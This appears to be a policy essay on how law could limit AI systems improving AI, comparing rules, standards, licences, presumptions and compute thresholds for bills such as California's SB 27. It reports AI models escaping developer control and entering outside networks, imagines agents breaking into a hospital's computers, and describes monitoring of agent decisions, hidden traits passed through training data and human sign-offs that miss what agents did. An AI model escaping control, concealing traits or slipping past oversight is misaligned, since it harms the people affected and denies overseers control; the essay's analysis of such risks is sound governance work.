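*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, is probably the most careful application of this theory to AI. Most of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They compare specific rules with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to "an acceptable level". They classify requirements by how specific they are, whereas Kaplow classifies laws by when their content is decided. But a duty that vague leaves nearly all of its content to be decided later, so their principles are also standards in Kaplow's sense.

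They recommend that lawmakers begin with principles, have regulators and third parties watch developers closely, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Before deploying a new system, for example, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The regulator would assess it and could demand changes. The law would contain more rules as good practice became clearer.

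Schuett and colleagues say this advice depends on seven assumptions, and that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if people contest them. More than two years later, they have held up unevenly:

- **A. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and evolve rapidly.** This still holds. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress report, found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but much less on how far it would speed up AI. Anthropic's measurements put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up by August 2026.
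- **B. Many safety practices are still nascent.** This is now only partly true. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so legislators can evidently write some duties down. For automated research in particular, practice is much less settled. Fist and colleagues were still asking a federal agency to develop guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.
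- **C. Developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices.** They probably still are, because they have the models and many of the leading researchers. But Adler says that there are already basic safety practices which companies "largely are not doing". If he is right, part of the problem is getting companies to adopt what exists, and a plain rule can do that.
- **D. Developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.** This holds, and Becker's whole case rests on it. Schuett and colleagues admit that it could favour either approach. Companies that cannot be trusted with a loose principle may also be the ones most likely to game a detailed rule.
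- **E. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.** This holds too. Fist and colleagues report that the vast majority of the information they would want about automated research falls outside any duty to disclose. SB 27's monthly reports would help with the information, though not with the expertise.
- **F. Regulators are better placed to assess company practices than to set detailed rules.** This is the most doubtful of the seven. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues thought that regulators already had some of the expertise to judge a safety case, or soon would. The comparison may well be right, but a regulator can be better at judging than at drafting and still not be good enough at either. How well evaluators actually judge is partly an empirical matter, and it bears directly on the cost of errors.
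- **G. Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.** This is plausible for the five companies that Becker has in mind, which can afford plenty of lawyers. It would be much less plausible for a start-up. Even a large company might find a cap that moves every quarter hard to plan around, since it has to arrange for data centres long before it uses them.

Most of the list therefore still supports starting with principles, at least for automated research. But a principle needs somebody competent to apply it, and the assumptions about regulators are not very reassuring on this point.

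SB 27 also departs from the GovAI advice. Under a high-level principle, a developer proposes its own way of keeping the risk acceptable and the regulator decides whether that is good enough. SB 27 would instead have the emergency services office choose the percentage and the length of the delay, which is the kind of detailed rule-setting that Schuett and colleagues think regulators do less well. A bill closer to their advice would let each developer propose its own limits and defend them in a safety case. This approach would make better use of what the companies know, but it would also lead to a different limit for each company and a lot of bargaining.

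California already has some experience of applying general duties to AI companies through SB 53, its transparency law for frontier developers, which passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that how the state implements the law matters for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. SB 27 would require much more of officials because it would involve setting the pace of research, not just the publication of safety frameworks.

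### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies already run a voluntary version of graduated limits. A company describes a dangerous level of ability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a good policy of this sort could be one way for a developer to comply with a general legal principle. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each included thresholds for AI research in their policies.

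OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either an agent better than human research scientists or a generation of progress at OpenAI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The High level called for stronger security, and the promise to "halt further development" that Sanders and Casar cite belongs to the Critical level.

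The first AI research threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. The second was a model that dramatically accelerated the growth of "effective compute", which counts efficiency improvements as well as extra chips. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one threshold for models that substantially sped up AI progress compared with past rates. Another covered models that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

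Capability thresholds are attractive because they are based on the abilities people are worried about. A compute limit of 10^25 operations covers a large model whether or not it can do research, while a threshold like Google DeepMind's applies only once the model can replace researchers. Capability thresholds also let most work continue, which a ban would not.

But these thresholds are much harder to apply than they look. There is no direct way to measure whether a model is as helpful as a mid-career engineer, so people at the company have to decide, perhaps by surveying researchers who now use the model for everything and barely remember working without it. OpenAI's measure of speed is more definite, but it gives a warning only after several months of very fast progress, when the model would already have done much of what the threshold was meant to prevent. An earlier sign, such as an agent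 that outperforms scientists, gives more time to respond but takes more judgement to apply.

The companies also control the wording of their policies. Anthropic has since rewritten its own without needing a regulator's permission. This freedom allows a company to fix a badly drawn threshold, but also to loosen one it is about to cross. A law could keep the flexibility and remove the conflict of interest by giving another body the power to change the thresholds. Much of the appeal of SB 27 comes from this, whether or not the emergency services office is the right body.

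### Building the capacity to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow automated research, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature could still sign, as could someone who wants one immediately but knows that no government can yet enforce it.

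Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to pace it is a good response. They found some empirical support for the first. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, and the research organisation METR estimates from a simple model that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Company leaders expect full automation by 2028. The other two rest more on qualitative argument, and Fist and colleagues say only that they cannot rule them out.

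They also say that "pacing" is vague and propose a two-step definition. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds after careful analysis. If a company passed a threshold, the government would then give it incentives to move compute and staff away from those activities. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build applications, or research ways to make automation safer and society more resilient.

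One advantage of this conditional form is that people who disagree about the future can agree to it. Those who think AI will never speed up its own development very much should expect companies never to reach the threshold, so they lose little by accepting it, while those who expect an intelligence explosion get a limit in the case they care about. A ban doesn't offer this compromise, because it applies whichever group is right. But the compromise only works if both groups accept the measurement, and their disagreement could easily shift to where the threshold should be.

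Fist and colleagues do not yet recommend imposing a pace on AI self-improvement. Their 23 recommendations are mostly preparations worth having even if the danger never came. They would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. They would also fund technology for verifying what happens in data centres and have the United States work on guidelines with China. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, but companies would share most of the technical detail voluntarily. Fist and colleagues worry that without such preparation, a frightening incident would lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

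They set five criteria for near-term policy, and SB 27, which came four months later, meets some better than others. They want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and a cap on research compute leaves companies free to serve more customers. If the cap covered all AI research, however, it would go well beyond activities that could cause "serious and irreversible harms". Whether the bill would impose little burden if the danger proved small depends on whether the limits apply only after findings are made. Another criterion is to avoid handicapping the more cautious developers, and a common cap does this reasonably well, at least among the companies it covers. They also want to avoid creating a regulatory body that is likely to be misused. Whether the bill meets that criterion depends heavily on how the office used its power to decide how fast some very large companies may work.

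### Leaving it to the courts

Some people would take case-by-case judgement further and do without a special regime. Dickinson argued in 2026 that the general common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, is sufficient. Suppose a company leaves its agents to train a new model unattended, and the agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue for negligence, and a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. The legislature would not need to define self-improvement or predict which methods were dangerous. The court would consider the facts of the case, and the standard of reasonable care could change as the industry learned.

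This is about as pure a standard as one can find. It also avoids making a regulator choose a percentage with little evidence. Also in 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, questioned whether policymakers can yet design good standards for AI. His doubt should trouble supporters of a ban as well, because people who don't know enough to write a good standard are unlikely to know enough to write a good prohibition.

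Common-law liability applies only after harm occurs, but it prevents many ordinary accidents because companies take care in advance to avoid paying damages. It works badly for very large accidents. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But a company with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, damages would not undo the harm, and there might be nobody able to collect them.

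A court also can't act unless someone knows what happened and brings a case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the escape of its models that summer. According to The San Francisco Focal, the company has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model got into outside networks. Fist and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Bonta insists that existing law applies to AI companies, and his suit is evidence that it does. Yet he is also sponsoring SB 27 to address the problems underlying the suit.

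Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before harm occurs, but the person asking has to show that the harm is coming. Outsiders would rarely have that evidence about automated research inside a private company. The common law therefore looks more useful as an addition to reporting duties than as a substitute for them.

Ball's doubt is harder to answer, because waiting until policymakers know more is usually good advice. Mowshowitz once held much the same view, and writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he hasn't become much more confident in the officials.

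## Designs that combine a fixed line with discretion

Anyone who distrusts both the foresight of legislators and the judgement of officials can still have the law fix part of the answer and leave the rest to officials. South Africa's constitution, for example, requires the police to bring anyone they arrest to court "as soon as reasonably possible", and within 48 hours, with some allowance for weekends. The police judge what is reasonable within that limit. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) attributes the clause's precision to the abuses of apartheid-era police, prosecutors and judges, most of whom were still in their jobs when it was drafted.

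Mixed designs for AI divide the decision in a similar way. They differ mainly in who has to act and who has to prove something before a company may go ahead.

### How rules soften and standards harden

Rules and standards also mix without anyone planning it. In "The Convergence of Rules and Standards" (2003), Schauer argued that the officials who apply them make the two more alike. They avoid the bad results of a strict rule by reading exceptions into it or declining to enforce it. They make a vague standard more definite with precedents, checklists and rules of thumb, partly because deciding every case from scratch is tiring.

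American criminal law has moved both toward fixed rules and away from them. The Federal Sentencing Guidelines were detailed rules meant to stop judges from giving very different sentences for the same crime, and the Supreme Court later softened them. Courts used to judge confessions mainly by whether the suspect had spoken voluntarily, but in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) the Supreme Court more or less dictated the warning that police officers now read from a card. Schauer suggests that limits set at round numbers soften more easily than others. Drivers expect some leeway with a limit of 55 mph, but a limit of 54 would seem to be meant exactly. The compute limits in AI law have so far been very round numbers.

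A higher authority can stop lower ones from turning a standard into a fixed rule. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) describes a Florida case about drug-sniffing dogs. The standard police must meet to search a car is "probable cause". Florida's Supreme Court turned it into a list of records that prosecutors had to produce, including the dog's training, certification and field performance. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2013 because it wanted judges to weigh all the circumstances. Coenen thinks the Court should be cautious about forbidding lower courts to turn standards into rules, because doing so keeps them from experimenting and keeps the Court from learning from the results.

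If Schauer is right, a ban on AI self-improvement will acquire exceptions whether or not the statute provides for them. Suppose an inspector finds that a company let an agent adjust one setting of a small model overnight. The inspector will probably not shut the company down, and the next company will cite that case. The legislature may do better to write the exceptions into the statute, where everyone can read them.

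Graduated limits would gradually become more like rules. Once a regulator has accepted three safety cases that rely on the same test, a fourth company will run that test and expect approval. Coenen argues that supporters of rules should sometimes tolerate a standard because rules can develop from it.

But convergence takes time and many cases. Traffic courts see thousands of speeding drivers, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Their regulator might have to decide the most important cases before it had any precedents. Even after years of convergence, a ban with exceptions would differ from a permission with conditions, because under the ban a company has to find an exception that fits.

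### A ban with a licence as the way out

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would combine a ban with a provision for exceptions. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, it would forbid recursive self-improvement, as well as models that, without human involvement, alter their own basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Companies could resume such work only once the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency had given its approval. A new federal agency would write the safety rules and license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

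Khanna shared a summary of the bill with CNBC in late September 2026. The headline of Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the bill as not yet introduced, and there appear to be no later reports that he has introduced it. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so he will probably have to introduce it in the next one.

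News accounts of the summary do not include a test for approval, and that test would largely determine what kind of law the bill would create. Before the agency opens, the bill would work as a plain ban. Afterwards, if the agency may approve whatever it considers safe enough, it would ask much the same questions as a court applying a ban on "unsafe" self-improvement. American drug law has this structure, though few people think of it as a ban on drugs. It forbids companies to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration finds it safe and effective.

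So the approval test could turn most of the ban back into a standard, but it would differ from a standard that a court applies after an accident. The company gets a decision before it trains the model, so it does not have to guess how a court would later rule. As under the Sanders and Casar bill, unclear evidence also counts against the company, which matters a great deal at present.

Khanna could keep the law closer to a rule by making the agency publish its criteria in advance. The criteria might, for instance, require a developer to pass named tests and have a person approve each successor model. Companies could then plan around these requirements, although the agency would have to know which tests to name.

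The weak point of this design is the pressure on regulators to grant exemptions. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) give that name to the waivers, exemptions and exceptions that regulators use to lift an obligation. Unrules can spare companies needless burdens and save regulators' resources, but too much discretion to grant them can give businesses undue influence over the law. Khanna's agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. With so few applicants, the agency could hardly refuse one without attracting attention, and the others would cite its first approval as a precedent.

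### A rule backed by an anti-abuse standard

Tax lawyers have long dealt with people who follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued in "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999) that a standard against abuse can make the rules simpler.

Suppose a tax rule gives sensible results for 99 common transactions and an absurd saving for one rare one. In most fields a drafter could ignore the rare case, but tax advisers will find it and sell it to their clients, and it will soon be common. The drafter then adds an exception, the advisers find another gap, and the code grows. If a general standard lets the authorities disregard transactions that abuse the rules, the drafter can write rules for the 99 common cases and leave the rare one to the standard.

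Suppose an AI law requires a company to get approval for any training run above 10^25 operations. The company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, stops, and then starts a "new" run from that model with another 6 × 10^24. Neither run crosses the line, but together they use 1.2 × 10^25. An anti-abuse clause could let the regulator add the runs together if the company split them mainly to avoid the limit. A rule that counts cumulative compute could also deal with this trick, but the clause would cover tricks that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

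Anti-abuse clauses normally work in one direction. A tax authority may say that a transaction was really something else, but the taxpayer who chose its form usually may not. Similarly, an anti-abuse standard would let an official keep out a bear under a "No dogs allowed" sign, but not let in a guide dog. A university that needed slightly more compute than the limit allowed for a harmless experiment would still have to stop. Supporters of a strict ban may well see this as an advantage, since they want officials to be able to extend the ban but never relax it.

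The clause also removes some of the certainty that made the rule attractive. Companies split training runs for ordinary engineering reasons, so a regulator would have to decide whether engineering or avoidance was the main reason. Courts applying the tax doctrines have had trouble with this sort of judgement. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, finds that courts traditionally weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case but ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which has made the decisions inconsistent. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions that the text or purpose of a statute can rebut.

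Uncertainty about what the law forbids would be harder to defend if violations carried criminal penalties. Schauer recounts that Montana's Supreme Court held the duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner too vague to support such penalties. A legislature could reserve prison for breaches of the numerical limit and let the regulator respond to abuse with fines or an order to stop.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

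A rebuttable presumption sets a fixed line but lets someone prove that the line gives the wrong result in a particular case. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission decides, and it can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk.

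A law on self-improvement could likewise presume that any training run without a person in charge is unsafe, and let the developer try to show otherwise. If the law on minimum resale prices had worked this way, the trial court in the *Leegin* handbag case would have heard the company's expert. Courts would still have presumed that such prices were harmful, but evidence against that presumption could have built up over the years.

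Presumptions matter most when the evidence is weak, because the side with the burden of proof then loses. Nobody can yet prove much about the safety of a closed loop, so a presumption of danger would at first work almost like a ban. If the science improved, more developers would rebut the presumption, and the law would loosen without an amendment. This is an advantage over a ban that only a legislature can lift, and the legislature would not have to predict when the science will be ready.

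The weak point of a rebuttable presumption is that the developer has most of the evidence and chooses what to show. It can run twenty tests and submit only the fifteen that went well, unless the law makes it disclose them all. The regulator also needs enough expertise to recognise a bad rebuttal. A demanding burden of proof helps somewhat. Schauer compares arguing against the plain words of a statute to swimming upstream, and rebutting the presumption should probably be about as hard.

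A safe harbour is a fixed set of conditions attached to a standard, such as a duty to keep the risk from automated research acceptable. Meeting the conditions counts as complying with the standard. For example, a regulator might accept any project that used less than 1% of a developer's compute and had an engineer approve every training run. Small projects would then have the certainty of a rule, and officials could spend their time on the large ones.

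Companies will arrange their work to fit inside a safe harbour, which is fine as long as its conditions still have something to do with safety. The conditions may not stay relevant for long. A requirement that an engineer approve the code, for example, means little once agents write more code than anyone reads. When a ban becomes obsolete, the people whose harmless work it stops will complain, but companies inside an obsolete safe harbour have no reason to mention that it gives legal protection to dangerous work.

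### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators can also set a date for a fixed line to expire or be reviewed. An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, ends the line unless the legislature renews it, whereas a scheduled review leaves it in force unless somebody changes it. The choice therefore determines who benefits when the legislature cannot agree.

In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But a law with an expiry date may still last a long time. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then extended the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016.

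A fixed end date suits lawmakers who do not know what AI research will look like in two years, and everyone can tell when it has arrived. But when a two-year ban ended, closed-loop research would become legal whether or not anyone had learned to do it safely, and some companies might have spent the two years buying chips so they could start immediately. Senator McNerney's SB 11, which KTVU describes as a temporary moratorium, would have this problem if it ended on a date alone.

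A ban that ends when a condition is met avoids the arbitrary date but gives power to whoever decides that the condition has been met. Accounts of the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill differ on who that is. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the pause lasts until Congress establishes federal safety rules, but according to Stan's report on the bill, it ends when a new department is staffed and has set its rules. A divided Senate could prolong the pause for years if Congress has to act, while an administration that disliked the pause could end it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules if the department decides.

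A legislature could reduce both problems by weakening the ban in stages instead of ending it. After two years, for example, the ban could become a licensing requirement, and later perhaps a presumption. That would prevent a sudden return to unrestricted research, though lawmakers would still have to guess how long each stage should last.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Fixed lines can last a long time even in a fast-moving science. The best-known example is the rule that researchers may not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. The committee accepted that embryos develop continuously, with no single obvious stopping point. It chose a limit just before the primitive streak usually appears. The streak is a band of cells that marks roughly the last stage at which an embryo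 can split into twins. The committee also thought the public needed a precise limit for reassurance.

Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 together with a licensing system. Researchers need a licence for any project on human embryos, and the regulator judges each application. Unlike Khanna's agency, which could permit companies to cross a fixed line, the regulator cannot license anyone to go past 14 days. In 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which the regulator may grant licences to include research into serious diseases, but did not change the 14-day limit. The regulator's discretion below the limit may have helped to protect it, since scientists could get much of what they wanted without crossing it.

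The 14-day limit on embryo research had little practical effect for about 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Calls to extend it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped prohibiting work beyond 14 days in its guidelines and left such projects to special review where the law allowed and the public supported them. This did not change British law, which only Parliament can amend. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator backed the same figure in 2024.

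Meanwhile scientists learned to build structures resembling early embryos from stem cells. The 1990 Act does not clearly cover these structures, so British researchers drew up a voluntary code for them in 2024. Technical progress had given reason to reconsider both the number of days and the definition of an embryo.

This history is evidence that able scientists will respect a line they could cross, since the teams of 2016 would surely have learned something from another few days. But they did not have rivals spending billions of dollars on the same experiment, and their profession was already used to the rule. A ban on closed-loop AI research would not have 25 years to become a habit before it was tested, because companies are already close enough to the line to want exceptions in the first year.

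### Compute thresholds since 2023

Compute thresholds have a much shorter and less settled history. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no publicly known model had then reached. The figure applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it was to keep up to date. In 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule with the same number. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the department had finished, so the adjustment procedure was never tested.

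In 2024 the EU set its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, a tenth of the American figure and low enough to cover some models already on sale. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much quicker than passing new legislation, and it lets the Commission respond to better hardware and training methods.

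The Commission has also made one of the Act's standards more like a rule. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by whether it "displays significant generality", which is hard to check. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, issued only about a year after the Act came into force, gave 10^23 operations as an indicative threshold for the models that count. Schauer's theory would predict something like this.

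SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, defines frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 training operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The state's Department of Technology reviews that definition every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations were due by 1 January 2027. A few weeks before that date, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which according to Mowshowitz would lower the threshold to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

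Lowering a threshold can make sense even while training runs are getting larger, because developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below both the old Californian line and the proposed one. The fourteen-day limit for embryos has meant the same thing since 1984, but a compute threshold that nobody adjusts will let more and more capable models through. It may also cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large runs.

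A compute threshold is therefore a poor candidate for a limit that only a legislature can change. SB 27's adjustable caps avoid the problem by letting an agency reset the numbers every quarter, but this requires trusting the agency. A middle course would let the agency tighten a threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to loosen it. Warnock's limit did not need such a provision, because the biology that made the number meaningful did not change.

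### Who would exercise the discretion elsewhere

All these designs need an official who can refuse a licence, hear a rebuttal or change a threshold, and few countries have one for AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI law and policy as of July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

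Prohibitions in these places cover what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Schwab and colleagues point out that such prohibitions are enforced only after harm occurs. A government could copy the wording of a ban on self-improvement into its law fairly quickly, but the licensing agency needed to make the ban tolerable would take years to build. Until the agency existed, a ban meant to be conditional would be absolute. And since the companies train their models in other countries, even a well-staffed agency would have little to license except the sale and use of the finished product.

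## What a ban on AI improving AI would catch and what it would miss

Whether a ban fits its purpose depends on what AI developers are doing when it takes effect. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research they had automated, so some definitions of the banned act can be tested against real conduct.

### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. Engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Claude's share of the code measures quantity and doesn't show who did the thinking, since an engineer may have told Claude exactly what to write.

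Anthropic's other well-known figure, 26%, comes closer to measuring that. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

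By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. Since Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, a regulator would probably want someone else to repeat the exercise before basing penalties on the result.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. METR looked into that at Anthropic's request and, as Ginns and colleagues report, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". This figure is unrelated to the 80% of code. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent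 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. By November they were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still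 failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At both companies, then, AI takes part in nearly everything but completes rather little alone. A ban has to set its limit somewhere between AI helping with a task and AI completing it alone.

### Three definitions and six activities

Over- and under-inclusiveness only make sense relative to a purpose. Suppose a legislature wants people to remain in control of how AI develops, which means that they understand what each new model is and can stop the process. It might forbid any of the following:

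- any contribution by an AI system to building its successor (a contribution ban);
- any training run that no human approved (an approval ban);
- any closed loop in which AI proposes, tests and adopts changes unaided (a closed-loop ban).

The table shows how these bans would apply to six activities. In the fifth row, a team of agents designs a new architecture (the basic structure of a model) and a manager approves it. In the last row, agents choose the design, train the model and put it into use without asking anyone.

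| Activity | Contribution ban | Approval ban | Closed-loop ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Caught, needlessly | Allowed, rightly | Allowed, rightly |
| AI-generated training data | Caught, mostly needlessly | Allowed, mostly rightly | Allowed, mostly rightly |
| Automated tuning of training settings | Caught, needlessly | Caught if nobody approves each trial run, needlessly | Caught if read literally, needlessly |
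| AI-run safety research | Caught if a successor uses the results, needlessly | Caught if agents start their own training runs, needlessly | Allowed unless agents also adopt the results, rightly |
| Agent team designs an architecture, a human signs at the end | Caught, rightly | Missed | Missed |
| Fully automated training run | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly | Caught, rightly |

The contribution ban would catch every case in the table, but it would also forbid most of what frontier developers do. If more than 90% of the measured work at Anthropic is at least a collaboration with AI, the company would have to stop or go back to the methods of 2023. Some supporters of a moratorium would welcome this, but they would do better to push for a ban on training new frontier models, because large training runs are easier to see from outside.

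AI-generated training data is a harder case than it looks. Most of it is mundane, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, but Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. They made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the effect largely depended on both models starting from the same base model. A worse trait could be passed on in the same way, and the person approving the training run would see only numbers, which is why the table includes the word "mostly".

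Tuning causes trouble for a different reason: a ban read literally would cover it, though nobody thinks it threatens human control. Before a large training run, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model changes at each step. For years they have left much of this to software that proposes a combination, trains a small model with it, measures the result and keeps whatever works best. This is a closed loop that proposes, tests and adopts changes without human help. A drafter could exempt searches among settings that a person listed beforehand, but that would stop working once AI agents began writing the lists, as they presumably will.

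The approval ban could hinder safety research such as Anthropic's experiment of April 2026. Such research normally involves training some models, and if the law counted each of these as a training run, a person would have had to approve each one. The legislature should exempt small runs in this case, but it would then have to set a figure for "small".

### A signature at the end

The fifth row matters most because the industry seems to be heading that way. Suppose agents spend three weeks on a new architecture, run 4,000 experiments and write a two-page summary. The research director reads the summary, finds it convincing and signs. The approval ban doesn't apply because a human has approved the training run, and the loop isn't closed because a human has adopted the change. Yet nobody at the company may understand why the new design works or what else it does.

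An anti-abuse standard would catch a signature that was plainly a sham, but this director is sincere. The legislature could instead require the person who approves a design to understand it. But a court or regulator would have to decide afterwards how much understanding was enough, so the rule would become a standard just where a rule was needed.

Requiring people to approve everything the agents do would also not work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. Its monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. Other software reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to a human. An official checking whether "a human was involved" could truthfully answer yes or no, depending on which part of the system they looked at.

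Ginns and colleagues would put the human decision earlier. Before a project began, researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could proceed at full speed, but before the agents changed the training process for the next model, or the tests it would have to pass, someone would have to submit a written case for human approval. This is better than one signature at the end, because the people who decide see each important change separately and can refuse one without abandoning three weeks of work. But it depends on the researchers recognising in advance which changes are important.

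How much the gap in the closed-loop ban matters depends on which danger one wants to prevent. The doubling that METR found took place at a company where, as of August, no measured work was fully autonomous, so a closed-loop ban, sensibly read, would apparently have done nothing to prevent it. Such a ban suits people who think the danger arises when humans are no longer involved at all, but those who worry mainly that AI is improving too fast for society to adapt should not expect much from it.

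Small differences in wording considerably change what a ban covers. OpenAI's stated aim is an AI researcher that works "under human supervision", which would fall outside a ban on loops with no human involvement, however little the people did. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. This matters legally because a model that trains a different model has not, strictly speaking, improved itself. A statute against systems that "modify themselves" might therefore miss the ordinary way of building a successor, whereas the Beijing scientists' 2024 red line covered both self-modification and building a successor.

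### Recursive self-improvement in AB 1

AB 1, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen SB 53, would classify recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk but would not ban it. This would add a process to a definition that SB 53 bases mainly on results: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage.

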